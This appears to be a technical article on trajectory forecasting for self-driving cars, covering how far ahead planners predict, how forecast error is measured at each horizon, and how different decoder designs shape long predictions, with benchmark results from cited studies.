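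In these runs, the simulated car knew exactly where the pedestrian would be up to 20 seconds ahead, so the results show the benefit of a long horizon without forecast error. With a real predictor, some of that benefit would be lost, and perhaps all of it at the longest horizons. An error of 1.5 metres, about the eight-second average for constant-velocity pedestrian forecasts in the Waymo data, is enough for a forecast to place someone on the pavement when they will be in the car's path.

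Long horizons also slowed the planner, which the researchers had set to produce 20 plans a second. Its lowest planning rate began to drop significantly at horizons beyond 7, 6 and 5 seconds for the three speeds. In one run with a 20-second horizon, the rate fell below 10 plans a second, the car's acceleration oscillated, and the braking became uncomfortable. The study therefore cannot show whether horizons beyond 15 seconds would help on a faster computer. It also used a single planner and one kind of encounter, in which the pedestrian never reacted to the car.

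### Why benchmarks stop where they do

Most researchers use the prediction horizon set by their dataset. The table gives the longest horizon that Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues list for each dataset. The last column applies the stopping formula to these horizons, assuming a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 metres per second squared.

| Dataset | Horizon | Highest speed with a comfortable stop inside the horizon |
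|---|---|---|
| Argoverse, Interaction, ApolloScape Trajectories (2019) | 3 s | 22 mph |
| ETH, UCY and SDD (2007–2016) | 4.8 s | 38 mph |
| NGSIM, highD, exiD, Lyft, Shifts (2007–2022) | 5 s | 40 mph |
| nuScenes (2019), Argoverse 2 (2021) | 6 s | 49 mph |
| Waymo Open Motion Dataset (2021) | 8 s | 67 mph |

Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues found that the choice of prediction horizon seems to depend on the length of the recordings, or on what earlier papers used, since a shared horizon makes results easy to compare. Argoverse 2, for example, uses six seconds because that is what remains of each recording after the model's input. These horizons have little to do with how long a vehicle takes to stop. The five seconds used with the motorway datasets NGSIM, highD and exiD is too short for a comfortable stop at normal motorway speeds, and a three-second benchmark doesn't test a model's predictions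 for the last two seconds of a comfortable stop from 40 mph.

### Longer horizons with imperfect forecasts

Several newer studies vary the horizon using imperfect forecasts. Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, ran one planner with three predictors on nuPlan, a closed-loop benchmark built from recorded city driving. The other vehicles reacted to the ego vehicle. The planner avoided an area around each forecast position, enlarging it where the predictor was less certain. The table shows the average position error of the best of five samples and nuPlan's overall driving score, which runs from 0 to 1.

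| Predictor | Error at 3 s | Error at 8 s | Score with 3 s | Score with 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.33 m | 4.71 m | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| HAICU | 0.38 m | 5.70 m | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Constant velocity | 0.57 m | 3.87 m | 0.70 | 0.72 |

HAICU had the largest prediction error at eight seconds but gave the best driving at that horizon, which Shah and colleagues attribute to its more realistic uncertainty estimates. With Trajectron++, lengthening the horizon to eight seconds cut the ego vehicle's progress along its route from 0.85 to 0.43 of the human driver's.

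The standard errors are about 0.05, so the change in each predictor's score between the two horizons could be noise, but the gap between HAICU and Trajectron++ at eight seconds is too large to be chance. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the horizon, because the time step changed too, from 0.3 seconds for the short forecasts to 0.8 seconds for the long ones. Both learned predictors were trained on a different dataset, which may be why neither beat constant velocity at eight seconds.

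Zhong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *CoPlanner*, changed only how far ahead a planner evaluated its candidate plans. On 1,118 nuPlan scenes, going from four seconds to eight raised the collision score from 98.2 to 98.7 out of 100 and also improved the time to collision. But comfort fell from 92.7 to 89.0, and the overall score from 93.0 to 92.0. The researchers attribute these drops to the car braking early and less smoothly for distant, hypothetical conflicts.

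Other tests show a similar pattern of early gains followed by losses. In *OWMDrive* (2026), a planner that uses a predicted future scene, extending the prediction from zero to three seconds raised the overall driving score slightly, from 87.6 to 88.4. The test did not go beyond three seconds, where long forecasts begin. In *BITS* (2022), a traffic simulator, horizons of 10 and 20 steps worked about equally well, but failure rates rose significantly at 50 and 80. Outside driving, *HaM-World* (2026) varied the planning horizon in four simulated control tasks without retraining the model. The best horizon in each task was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, results in three of the tasks were 9% to 86% worse than at the standard setting, and planning took three to five times as much computation.

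Long forecasts can also make a car slower without making it unsafe. The planner in *Steins;Gate Drive* (2026) relies on a language model that takes seconds to answer, so it keeps using an old forecast while it waits. As the horizon grew from 1 to 12, the average speed dropped from 73 to 50 kilometres an hour because outdated forecasts made the car drive more cautiously. A separate check at run time prevented collisions, and none occurred at any setting.

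A planner can avoid long forecasts if it has another way to judge where a short plan leaves the vehicle. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026) describes a controller that predicts surrounding vehicles for only one second, assuming constant acceleration. A learned penalty on the plan's final state takes the place of longer predictions. Over that second, constant acceleration was more accurate than a model in which each driver reacts to the car ahead. The penalty depends on what happened in training, so it may be unreliable in rare situations.

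### Using the near and far parts differently

*Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, a survey from 2025, separates the uses of a forecast by time. The survey assigns the first one to two seconds to sudden events such as hard braking, and the rest to decisions such as merging. The stopping times suggest a rule that puts numbers on this division and adjusts them to speed:

- **Up to the emergency stopping time**, 2.7 seconds at 40 mph, the planner rejects any plan that collides in any plausible mode.
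- **From there to the comfortable stopping time**, 5 seconds at 40 mph, it weighs the modes by their probability and may brake up to the comfortable limit.
- **Beyond that**, the forecast may influence the choice of lane and small changes of speed, but never causes firm braking.

At the junction, the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second, so the boundaries are 1.75 and 3 seconds. The possible left turn is 5.5 seconds away, so at first the planner only slows slightly. If the car held its speed, the conflict would enter the middle zone after 2.5 seconds, with 30 metres left, and the strict zone after 3.75 seconds, with 17.5 metres left, the distance the car needs to stop comfortably. By then the oncoming car's speed has usually made the forecast much more certain.

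CoPlanner applies a similar rule with a fixed boundary. It discards plans that fail a check over the first four seconds, then averages each remaining plan's score over several eight-second futures. This restored comfort to 94.3 and gave an overall score of 93.1, compared with 93.0 for the four-second evaluation. However, the collision score was 98.3, so most of the gain from looking eight seconds ahead disappeared. When scores are averaged over three futures, two good ones can outweigh a crash in the third, which is a reason to give severe outcomes extra weight. Zhong and colleagues list the fixed boundary as a limitation.

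The far part of the forecast can also be coarser. *Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Ground Vehicles* (2026), a review, describes a controller that uses short time steps nearby and longer ones further ahead. With steps of 0.1 seconds for the first two seconds and 0.5 seconds from there to eight, a plan has 32 steps, compared with 80 if every step were 0.1 seconds. The review also gives an example rule that shortens the horizon above a certain speed. That may suit a controller that only follows a path, but stopping requires a longer horizon at higher speeds.

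Another option is to extend the horizon only when needed. In *Conflict-Predictive Variable Horizons in Multi-Drone Distributed Model Predictive Control* (2026), each drone lengthens its horizon far enough to include a predicted encounter. The safety guarantee comes from a minimum horizon that does not depend on the prediction, so a wrong forecast only delays the drone's reaction and does not break the guarantee.

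All these boundaries hold only if stopping is a safe response. On a motorway slip road it usually isn't, so the duration of the manoeuvre sets the minimum prediction horizon. A car that joins at 15 metres per second and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared takes seven seconds to reach 65 mph, and the planner needs a forecast of the gap throughout.

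## Measuring forecast error at each horizon

A planner that treats the near and far parts of a forecast differently needs an estimate of the error at each second. Most measurements start from the *displacement error*, the straight-line distance between an agent's predicted and recorded positions at the same moment.

### Average and final error

With ŷ(t) for the predicted position, y(t) for the recorded one and T for the number of time steps,

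ADE = (1/T) · Σ ‖ŷ(t) − y(t)‖

FDE = ‖ŷ(T) − y(T)‖

Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean error over every step up to the horizon, and final displacement error (FDE) is the error at the last step. Neither shows the error's direction, although a sideways error usually matters more than an equally large one along the road. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) therefore reports lengthwise and sideways errors separately when scoring six-second paths for the ego vehicle.

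When a predictor outputs several modes, benchmarks usually score the one that came closest to what happened:

minADE_K = smallest ADE among K modes

minFDE_K = smallest FDE among K modes

According to Yao, K is usually 1 or 6, and if a model outputs more than K modes, only the K most probable count. minFDE₁ is therefore the final error of the most probable mode. Taking the best of K modes is reasonable because a recording contains only one of the possible futures, and a predictor should not lose points for also listing a left turn that the driver might have made. But picking the best mode requires knowing the outcome, and a car on the road has to act before the outcome is known. *PhaseShift* (2026), which predicts traffic at junctions with signals, calls this use of the outcome an "oracle advantage" over models that make a single forecast.

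The best mode can also differ from one agent to the next. If two cars approach a narrow bridge, minADE may combine a future in which one car goes first with a future in which the other does, although together they end in a collision. Scene-level scores avoid this by choosing one complete future for all A agents:

minSADE_K = smallest value, over the K futures, of (1/A) · Σ ADE of each agent

### Six forecasts for one car

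Suppose a car slows down behind a bus, and a predictor had made these six forecasts of its position eight seconds ahead. (The numbers are illustrative.)

| Mode | Probability | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 14 m |
| B | 0.05 | 1.5 m |
| C | 0.15 | 9 m |
| D | 0.10 | 22 m |
| E | 0.10 | 11 m |
| F | 0.05 | 30 m |

The best-of-six error, minFDE₆, is 1.5 metres, which would be a good leaderboard result, but the most likely mode is 14 metres off. Weighting each error by its probability gives 0.55 × 14 + 0.05 × 1.5 + 0.15 × 9 + 0.10 × 22 + 0.10 × 11 + 0.05 × 30 = 13.9 metres. According to *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026), many industry planners use at most three modes. The best error among the three most likely modes here is 9 metres.

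Real predictors can perform just as unevenly across metrics. *SHARP* (Prutsch, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) lists results for six-second forecasts on the nuScenes test set. The model with the lowest best-of-five average error, 1.02 metres, had the highest final error for its most likely mode, 9.20 metres. The paper's own model had errors of 1.13 and 6.02 metres.

### Misses and precision

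A *miss* is a case in which none of the K modes ends close enough to the recorded position, and the miss rate is the share of such cases. Argoverse 2 uses a fixed radius of 2 metres, so the six-mode forecast is not a miss, because mode B is 1.5 metres off. Waymo's *Motion Prediction*, which sets out the rules of the company's public benchmark, has separate limits for sideways and lengthwise error:

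| Horizon | Sideways limit | Lengthwise limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1 m | 2 m |
| 5 s | 1.8 m | 3.6 m |
| 8 s | 3 m | 6 m |

These limits apply to agents that start at more than 11 metres per second. They shrink for slower agents, to half these values below 1.4 metres per second.

Waymo's miss rate can stay level while forecast error grows, because the error it allows triples between three and eight seconds. At eight seconds, a forecast that puts a fast car 5.9 metres too far along the road still counts as correct. *Prediction-Driven Motion Planning* (Steiner, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) applied Waymo's metrics to nuPlan recordings. The baseline model's miss rate was 15.8% at three seconds, 14.8% at five and 16.1% at eight, while the final error of the best of its six forecasts rose from 0.54 metres at three seconds to 1.75 metres at eight.

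Waymo's *mean average precision* (mAP) also depends on how a predictor ranks its modes. The calculation sorts agents into eight groups by the shape of their recorded path, such as straight, left turn or stationary. Within each group, it ranks all agents' modes together from most to least confident. A mode is correct if it is within the miss limits, but only the most confident correct mode for each agent counts. At each point in the ranking, *precision* is the share of modes so far that are correct, and *recall* is the share of agents for which a correct mode has appeared.

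In Waymo's worked example, two agents have seven modes between them, and the first and third in the list are correct. Precision is 100% when recall reaches 50% and 66.7% when recall reaches 100%, so the average precision is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.667 = 0.83. Averaging over the eight groups gives the mAP. Standard mAP counts further correct modes for the same agent as wrong, while *soft mAP*, which Waymo uses to rank its leaderboard, ignores them.

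If the car behind the bus were the only one in its group, its correct mode would be fifth or sixth in the list, and its average precision would be at most 0.2. If mode B had been the most confident, the average precision would have been 1. mAP scores an error of half a metre the same as one just inside the limit. It also uses only the order of the confidences, so a predictor that is far too confident about everything can still score well.

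Improving one of these scores can worsen another. *Mode-as-Sequence* compares two ways of training the same model. The usual method adjusts the mode closest to the recorded path, while the new one adjusts the highest-ranked mode that is close enough. On Waymo's validation data, the new method raised mAP from 0.409 to 0.420 and cut the miss rate from 15.0% to 14.6%, but minFDE rose from 1.15 to 1.19 metres.

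### Probability and spread

*Brier-minFDE* adds a penalty for giving the best mode a low probability, p:

Brier-minFDE = minFDE + (1 − p)²

For the car behind the bus, the score is 1.5 + 0.95² = 2.4 metres. If mode B's probability were 0.55, the score would be 1.7 metres. The penalty cannot exceed 1, so at eight seconds it is small compared with the 14-metre error of the most likely mode. In six-second forecasts by the model of Prutsch and colleagues, the average penalty was 0.62, versus 0.69 if all six modes had the same probability.

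*Negative log-likelihood* (NLL) evaluates the whole predicted distribution. Many predictors output a Gaussian distribution around each mode at each time step, with a mean μₖ and a spread Σₖ. The score is

NLL(t) = −ln Σ pₖ · N(y(t); μₖ(t), Σₖ(t))

where N is the Gaussian density at the recorded position, and lower is better. Suppose all six modes have the same spread in every direction. With a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the NLL for the car behind the bus is 7.9. With 2 metres it is 6.5, and with 5 metres it is 7.4. A predictor therefore does worse if its spread is either too narrow or too wide. Swapping the probabilities of modes A and B at a spread of 2 metres would lower the NLL to 4.1.

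NLL is hard to interpret because it is not measured in metres, and a single value does not show whether the position, the probability or the spread was wrong. A few outcomes far outside a narrow predicted spread can also dominate the average. Bouzidi and colleagues use a variant, minNLL, that counts only the best of K modes, and identifying that mode again requires knowing the outcome.

*Coverage* tests the spread directly. If a predictor draws a region that should contain the agent 90% of the time, coverage at time t is the share of cases in which it did:

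coverage(t) = (number of agents inside their region at t) / (number of agents)

For a Gaussian with the same standard deviation in all directions, the 90% region is a circle with a radius of 2.15 standard deviations, or 4.3 metres for a standard deviation of 2 metres. If these circles contain the true positions of only 150 of 200 agents at eight seconds, coverage is 75% and the predictor is overconfident. Its coverage may still be close to 90% at three seconds, so coverage needs to be measured separately at each time step.

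Coverage should be reported with the size of the region, because a circle 100 metres wide would contain almost every agent but leave the ego vehicle nowhere to go. Overall coverage can also be right while coverage for turning cars is far too low. And if coverage is 90% at every step, fewer than 90% of agents may stay inside their regions for the whole eight seconds, because different agents can leave at different times. Conformal prediction, explained in the section on safety margins, can correct regions that are too small.

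### Plotting error against time

*Hi-FLoop* (2026) reports prediction error at each second from one to eight seconds ahead. Its model predicts all agents in a scene together and feeds its own output back in half a second at a time. The researchers tested it on 955 scenes of mixed traffic filmed by drones. The table shows the average final error of the best of eight complete futures, and a fitted curve.

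| Horizon | Measured error | Fitted error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 0.77 m | 0.75 m |
| 4 s | 1.39 m | 1.40 m |
| 5 s | 2.21 m | 2.26 m |
| 6 s | 3.30 m | 3.35 m |
| 7 s | 4.69 m | 4.67 m |
| 8 s | 6.38 m | 6.23 m |

The curve is a power law, E(t) = c · tᵇ. Taking logarithms gives

ln E = ln c + b · ln t

so if both axes are logarithmic, the errors lie on a straight line with slope b. A least-squares fit to the six measured values gives E(t) = 0.0708 · t^2.153. The exponent is close to the 2 that missed braking or turning would produce, although other causes are possible.

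The error grew by a factor of 1.80 between three and four seconds but only 1.36 between seven and eight, so the growth was not exponential, which would require a constant factor. The power law is also slightly off at the end, where the measured error grows faster than the curve, so extending the curve to ten seconds would probably underestimate the error.

A power law also explains why the average error over the whole horizon is so much lower than the final error. The average of c · tᵇ from 0 to T is the final value divided by b + 1. With an exponent of 2.15 and a final error of 6.38 metres, the average should be 6.38 / 3.15 = 2.03 metres, and the ADE in *Hi-FLoop* is 2.05 metres. Two predictors can have the same ADE and very different final errors. One that is always 1 metre off has an ADE of 1 metre over eight seconds, and so does one that is perfect for six seconds and then drifts steadily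 to an error of 8 metres.

Averaging ADE over several horizons also gives the early seconds more weight. Waymo ranks models by their average score at three, five and eight seconds, and many papers average ADE in the same way. Because the ADEs at five and eight seconds both include the first three seconds, those three seconds get 66% of the weight in the combined figure, while the last three get only 12.5%.

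An average over agents can also hide a few large errors, as in the example of 100 drivers, some of whom brake unexpectedly. At eight seconds, the median error in that example is zero, and the 95th percentile is about 20 metres. A useful plot therefore shows at least the average, the median and a high percentile.

A plot of error against horizon should use the same agents at every point. *Hi-FLoop*'s results for individual agents include only those with a recorded position at a given horizon, so the group can change from one second to the next. *PhaseShift* tests horizons of 2, 5 and 10 seconds in separate rollouts, each on its own set of 1,000 scenes per site, so differences between horizons may partly reflect differences between scenes.

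### Current results from three to eight seconds

According to Waymo's *Challenges*, there are no formal competitions in 2026, although the leaderboards remain open. Bouzidi and colleagues found that only 8 centimetres separated the top 20 entries on Waymo's leaderboard.

In *Perceiving the Near, Reasoning the Distant*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues reported the first best-of-six final error below 1.75 metres at eight seconds on Waymo's data, using NDPNet, a model whose design is described in the next section. *Hi-FLoop* cites the corrected figure released with the code, 1.751 metres.

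The table compares final errors in metres. When researchers tested several models, it shows the one they proposed, except for Steiner and colleagues, where it shows the baseline.

| Source and data | Forecast scored | 3 s | 5 s | 6 s | 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prutsch and colleagues, Argoverse 2 | Likeliest mode | 1.36 | 2.93 | 3.85 | – |
| Prutsch and colleagues, Argoverse 2 | Best of six | 0.48 | 0.94 | 1.20 | – |
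| Hu and colleagues, Waymo | Best of six | – | – | – | 1.75 |
| Steiner and colleagues, nuPlan | Best of six whole scenes | 0.54 | 0.95 | – | 1.75 |
| *Hi-FLoop*, drone recordings | Best of eight | 0.41 | 1.11 | 1.62 | 2.81 |
| *Hi-FLoop*, drone recordings | Best of eight whole scenes | 0.77 | 2.21 | 3.30 | 6.38 |

The datasets and the choice of agents differ between rows, so the table cannot be used to rank the models. Comparisons within a source are more informative. In Prutsch and colleagues' results, the error of the most likely mode was 2.8 times that of the best of six modes at three seconds, and 3.2 times at six seconds. In *Hi-FLoop*, requiring one future to fit the whole scene roughly doubled the error at three seconds and more than doubled it at eight.

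The rows for Prutsch and colleagues overstate how fast error grows because the recordings last only 11 seconds, so longer forecasts have less history to work from. The model had eight seconds of history for the three-second forecast but only five for the six-second one. Cutting the history from six seconds to three raised the most likely mode's error at five seconds from 2.93 metres to 4.07.

None of these sources reports the error of the most likely mode at eight seconds. If the ratio of that error to the best-of-six error were the same at eight seconds as at six, a best-of-six error of 1.75 metres would imply about 5.6 metres for the most likely mode. This is a rough estimate that combines different models and datasets.

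### Splitting the results

Averages over all road users mix very different problems. *Mode-as-Sequence* gives separate results on Waymo's data, averaged over the three horizons:

| Road user | minFDE₆ | Miss rate | Overlap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 1.40 m | 11.3% | 4.7% |
| Pedestrians | 0.71 m | 7.8% | 26.2% |
| Cyclists | 1.41 m | 17.1% | 7.4% |

The overlap rate is the share of agents whose most confident forecast overlaps with another road user. Pedestrians have the smallest position errors but by far the highest overlap rate, probably because they often walk close together. Cyclists have about the same position errors as vehicles, but their forecasts count as misses more often, partly because the error limits are tighter for slower agents.

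The same error is a larger share of the distance travelled for a slow agent than for a fast one. After eight seconds, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second has covered 11 metres, so a 2-metre error is 18% of that distance. A car at 15 metres per second has covered 120 metres, so the same error is less than 2%. Dividing error by distance travelled makes forecasts comparable across speeds, but a 2-metre error is still enough to put either agent in the ego vehicle's path.

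Splitting by manoeuvre prevents common, easy cases from outweighing rare, hard ones. If 90% of cars go straight with an error of 1 metre and 10% turn with an error of 8 metres, the average error is 1.7 metres. For this reason, Waymo's mAP gives each of its eight path shapes equal weight, although the score for a rare shape such as a U-turn depends on few examples. The 2024 edition of *Motion Prediction* changed how it assigns paths to groups, so earlier and later mAP scores are not strictly comparable.

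*SAIL* splits its results by difficulty, reporting the 1% to 5% of cases with the largest errors separately. When comparing two predictors this way, it is best to choose the hard cases with a third model, because otherwise each predictor would be scored on a different set of cases.

### How much a forecast changes between cycles

Benchmarks usually test one forecast per scene, but a car makes a new one several times a second. Bouzidi and colleagues measure *temporal consistency*, which is how far the forecast for the same future moment moves from one cycle to the next, divided by the agent's speed:

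TC = ‖x̂(t, N) − x̂(t+1, N−1)‖ / v

Here x̂(t, N) is the position forecast at cycle t for N steps ahead. One cycle later, the same moment is N − 1 steps ahead. A lower value means a steadier forecast.

If the most likely mode for the oncoming car at the junction switches between two cycles from going straight to turning, the car's eight-second forecast moves by about 40 metres. Dividing that by the car's speed of 10 metres per second gives a TC of 4 seconds. If the forecast moves by only half a metre, TC is 0.05 seconds.

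In simulated driving, Bouzidi and colleagues found averages of 2.6 to 3.2 seconds for four versions of the predictors MTR and Wayformer, and 5.5 to 6.1 seconds for two versions of Autobot. They suggest that Autobot scored higher because it gave its modes similar probabilities, so the order of the modes kept changing. Even the lowest average is surprisingly high, since 2.6 seconds at 10 metres per second would be a jump of 26 metres every cycle. Slow agents may account for much of these high averages, because dividing by a speed close to zero turns a small change into a large score. Setting a minimum value for v would avoid this problem.

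A consistent forecast can still be wrong. The constant-velocity predictor had one of the best consistency scores, 1.08, but its final error in the same scenes was 8.2 metres, compared with a best-of-six error of 2.0 metres for the full Wayformer. Forecasts should also change when a driver starts to brake. Temporal consistency is therefore useful mainly for comparing predictors of similar accuracy. Measuring it also requires a rule for matching modes between cycles, since the third mode in one cycle may be a different manoeuvre from the third in the next.

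### Errors that affect the plan

A 10-metre error for a car driving away on a side road may not matter at all, while a 1-metre error for a cyclist beside the ego vehicle may matter a lot. One simple way to account for this is to test only on scenes where the ego vehicle has to interact with someone. Bouzidi and colleagues look for a point where the paths of two road users cross or merge, and calculate

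ΔTTCP = smallest value over time of | d₁/v₁ − d₂/v₂ |

where d is each road user's distance to that point and v is their speed. A value of at most 3 seconds means that they would have arrived at nearly the same time. At the junction, the ego vehicle is 5.5 seconds from the crossing point and the oncoming car 4 seconds, so the difference is 1.5 seconds, and the scene qualifies.

Wayformer's best-of-six final error was 1.23 metres on the full nuPlan validation set and 1.95 metres on the 50 scenes that the researchers chose with this method. They attribute the increase mainly to the harder scenes, though the planner's own behaviour may have contributed.

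A finer method weights each agent's error, eᵢ, by how much the cost of the ego vehicle's plan would change if that agent were a metre away from where it is:

weighted error = Σ wᵢ eᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose the errors are 2 metres for the car ahead, 4 for an oncoming car and 12 for a car on a side road, and the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0. The plain average is 6 metres and the weighted error is 2.7. Halving the error for the car on the side road would reduce the plain average to 4 metres but leave the weighted error unchanged. The weights should come from the recorded future. If they came from the forecast, a car that the predictor wrongly placed far away would get almost no weight, even though this kind of error causes collisions.

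Another option is to measure the *regret* of the plan, which is the extra cost of planning with the forecast instead of with the true future:

regret = J(plan based on forecast) − J(plan based on true future)

Both costs, J, are calculated against what really happened. Regret is zero if the forecast's errors didn't change the plan. The main weakness of regret is that it depends on the planner, so a predictor can look good with one planner and bad with another. It also assumes that the other drivers would have done the same whatever the ego vehicle did. Closed-loop tests are needed to find out whether any of these scores predicts how well a car drives.

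### A measurement protocol

1. Choose the agents and scenes before testing, and use the same ones at every horizon, with the same length of history. Include a constant-velocity forecast as a baseline.
2. Record the final error at every second up to the horizon, for the likeliest mode, the best of three and the best of six. Give lengthwise and sideways errors separately, and state whether the best mode is chosen per agent or per scene.
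3. Plot the average, median and 95th percentile against time on logarithmic axes, and fit the exponent from three seconds onwards.
4. At three, five and eight seconds, add the miss rate with its limits, Brier-minFDE, NLL, and the coverage and size of the 90% region.
5. Repeat the results by type of road user, starting speed and manoeuvre, with the number of cases in each group.
6. Run the predictor on consecutive cycles and measure temporal consistency, with a minimum speed.
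7. Report errors separately for agents whose paths conflict with the ego vehicle's, and calculate regret if a planner is available.
8. Estimate how much of a difference could be chance. *Mind the Privileged-to-Camera Gap* (2026), which predicts the ego vehicle's own path, trains each model three times from different random starting points. It picks the version to test using only validation data, and runs the test set once for each. It then recalculates the results on many random resamples of whole routes. Resampling routes instead of single forecasts matters because forecasts from the same drive tend to be wrong together.

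## Choosing how the model writes out a long trajectory

An eight-second forecast at ten positions a second is a list of 80 points. The network's *encoder* summarizes the map and each agent's past motion, and its *decoder* turns that summary into the 80 points. A decoder can do this in several ways, and the choice affects where errors enter the forecast, how they spread and how long the computation takes.

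### Five kinds of decoder

| Decoder | Network passes for 8 s | How an error spreads | Typical sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All points at once | 1 | Each point has its own error | Kinked headings, far end off the road |
| Step by step | 16 to 80 | Every later step inherits it | Slow departure from the lane |
| Chunks of 1 to 2 s | 4 to 8 | From one chunk to the next | A kink where two chunks meet |
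| Endpoint first | 2 | Backwards, from the endpoint to the first seconds | Wrong speed from the start |
| Controls through a motion model | 1 | It adds up over time | A smooth path that leaves the lane |

A one-shot decoder outputs all the points in a single pass, so errors cannot build up from step to step, but nothing forces neighbouring points to fit together. At 10 metres per second, points a tenth of a second apart are 1 metre apart. If one is 5 centimetres too far left and the next is 5 centimetres too far right, the heading between them is wrong by about 6 degrees. A car cornering hard, at 4 metres per second squared, turns only 2.3 degrees in that time. Such a mistake barely changes the displacement error. The decoder also predicts the far end of the path poorly, because it works from a summary centred on the agent's present position. *FutureNet-LOF* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2024)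 shows a crossroads where a one-shot model's trajectories run off the edge of the road.

Step-by-step decoders extend the path by a tenth of a second to half a second at a time and feed each result back in. Some pick each step from a fixed list of short movements, much as a language model picks the next word. They can sample any number of futures, which software then groups into six. Each step can account for where the other agents are by then, but the errors compound as in the recursive bound. The path can gradually leave the lane even though each step looks plausible.

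Decoding in chunks is a compromise, with fewer handovers than step-by-step decoding and more up-to-date information than a single pass. *DONUT* (2025), discussed below, shows an example in which the older model QCNet produces a trajectory with a visible break where two chunks join. *MoCAR* (2026) reduces the risk of such breaks by making neighbouring chunks share a point. It also found that lengthening the chunks reduces the number of steps but gradually lowers accuracy.

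An endpoint-first decoder chooses where the agent will end up, then fills in the path. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) describes HOME, a 2021 model that outputs a heatmap of possible endpoints with cells half a metre wide. A separate step picks endpoints from the heatmap, and a second network connects each one to the agent's last known position. The heatmap can represent several distinct futures, but it is large, with 40,000 cells per agent for a square 100 metres wide. A bad endpoint can also make an otherwise good short-term forecast worse. Suppose the endpoint at eight seconds is 8 metres too far along the road. The path is then already 1.1 metres off at three seconds if the decoder spreads the difference as a steady acceleration, and 3 metres off if it assumes a higher speed throughout.

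The fifth kind of decoder outputs accelerations, a, and path curvatures, κ, instead of positions. A simple motion model turns them into speed v, heading θ and position (x, y), with Δt as the time step:

v(k+1) = v(k) + a(k) · Δt

θ(k+1) = θ(k) + v(k) · κ(k) · Δt

x(k+1) = x(k) + v(k) · cos θ(k) · Δt

y(k+1) = y(k) + v(k) · sin θ(k) · Δt

With limits on a and κ, every output is a path that a car can drive, and the arithmetic takes almost no compute. Even if the network produces all 80 pairs of controls in one pass, the motion model adds up their errors. At 15 metres per second, a constant curvature error of 0.001 per metre (a bend with a one-kilometre radius) moves the path 1 metre sideways after three seconds and 7.2 metres after eight. Training on the positions the motion model computes, instead of on the controls, helps because the network can then learn to choose later controls that offset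 earlier errors.

Any of these decoders can collapse to one mode, because the usual cause is *winner-takes-all* training, which adjusts only the mode closest to the recorded path. In one scene from Knoche and colleagues' 2026 paper, going straight and turning right were much more likely than turning left, and the model put all its modes on those two futures. At the junction, a planner using such a forecast would have no warning of the oncoming car's left turn.

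### One pass against several

Few papers compare one-shot and stepwise decoding while keeping everything else the same. *Query Centric Trajectory Prediction* (2023), which introduced QCNet, comes close by changing only the number of chunks and whether a *refinement* stage follows. Refinement takes the complete proposed trajectory and outputs corrections to it. The table shows the best-of-six final error in metres.

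| Decoder | 3 s forecast, Argoverse 1 | 6 s forecast, Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0.92 | 1.47 |
| Two chunks | 0.90 | 1.42 |
| Three chunks | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| Three chunks and refinement | 0.89 | 1.27 |
| Six chunks and refinement | – | 1.27 |

Splitting the six-second forecast into three chunks cut the error by 5%, and refinement cut it by a further 9%. At three seconds, the two together cut the error by only 3%. Part of this difference may be due to the data, because the results come from different datasets and the paper notes that most agents in Argoverse 1, the three-second dataset, behave in simple ways.

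Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on six-second forecasts from Argoverse 2. Their one-shot baseline had a best-of-six final error of 1.36 metres. Decoding in three chunks reduced the error to 1.21 metres, and refining a one-pass forecast once was almost as good, at 1.22 metres. Combining the two reduced it to 1.19 metres.

Both methods read the map again around the predicted endpoint, and this seems to matter more than predicting in steps. When the researchers kept the chunks and the refinement but supplied the map only at the start, the error rose from 1.19 to 1.31 metres, close to the one-shot result. The most likely mode's final error rose from 4.06 to 4.93 metres, worse than the one-shot model's 4.09, so feeding a forecast back in without new map information can make the prediction less accurate.

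Decoding in chunks with refinement cut the best-of-six error by 12.5%, but the error of the trajectory the model ranked first fell only from 4.09 metres with one pass to 4.06. The better decoder made it more likely that one of the six trajectories was close to the truth, so a planner that follows only the top-ranked one would see little benefit.

Evidence from other settings is harder to interpret. *AutoTraces* (2026) compared step-by-step and one-pass prediction for robot navigation, and the step-by-step version was better at every horizon on a dataset absent from training. But the two versions also differed in how well the format of the past path matched that of the future path, and predicting a robot's route among pedestrians is a different task from forecasting traffic. Knoche and colleagues' 2026 paper lists best-of-six final errors on Waymo's test set, averaged over three, five and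 eight seconds. The error was 1.06 metres for DriveGPT, which decodes step by step, and 1.05 metres for IMPACT, which outputs six complete trajectories directly. The models differ in many other ways, so the similar errors show only that step-by-step decoding can be competitive.

A cleaner test would change only the length of the chunks, keep the encoder, training, number of modes and computing time the same, and report the error at each second.

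### DONUT: one network for past and future

*DONUT* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2025) addresses a weakness in QCNet, whose encoder summarises the past once. The decoder uses that summary for all later chunks, although the other agents have moved by then. DONUT replaces the encoder and decoder with a single network that processes motion one second at a time. After the last recorded second, the network uses each forecast as its next input.

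At every step, the model moves its reference point to the end of the path so far and takes in lanes and agents within 50 metres of it. A car travelling at 15 metres per second leaves the 50-metre radius around its starting point after 3.3 seconds, and a decoder with its reference point fixed there would then have no direct input about the lanes beside the car.

DONUT is also trained on an extra task called *overprediction*. At each step, the model predicts the next second and the one after it, and is trained on both. The car discards the later prediction when driving, so the task adds no running time. The table gives best-of-six errors for six-second forecasts on the Argoverse 2 validation set.

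| Model | Final error | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 1.253 m | 0.720 m |
| DONUT, basic version | 1.198 m | 0.745 m |
| With overprediction | 1.193 m | 0.728 m |
| With refinement | 1.218 m | 0.751 m |
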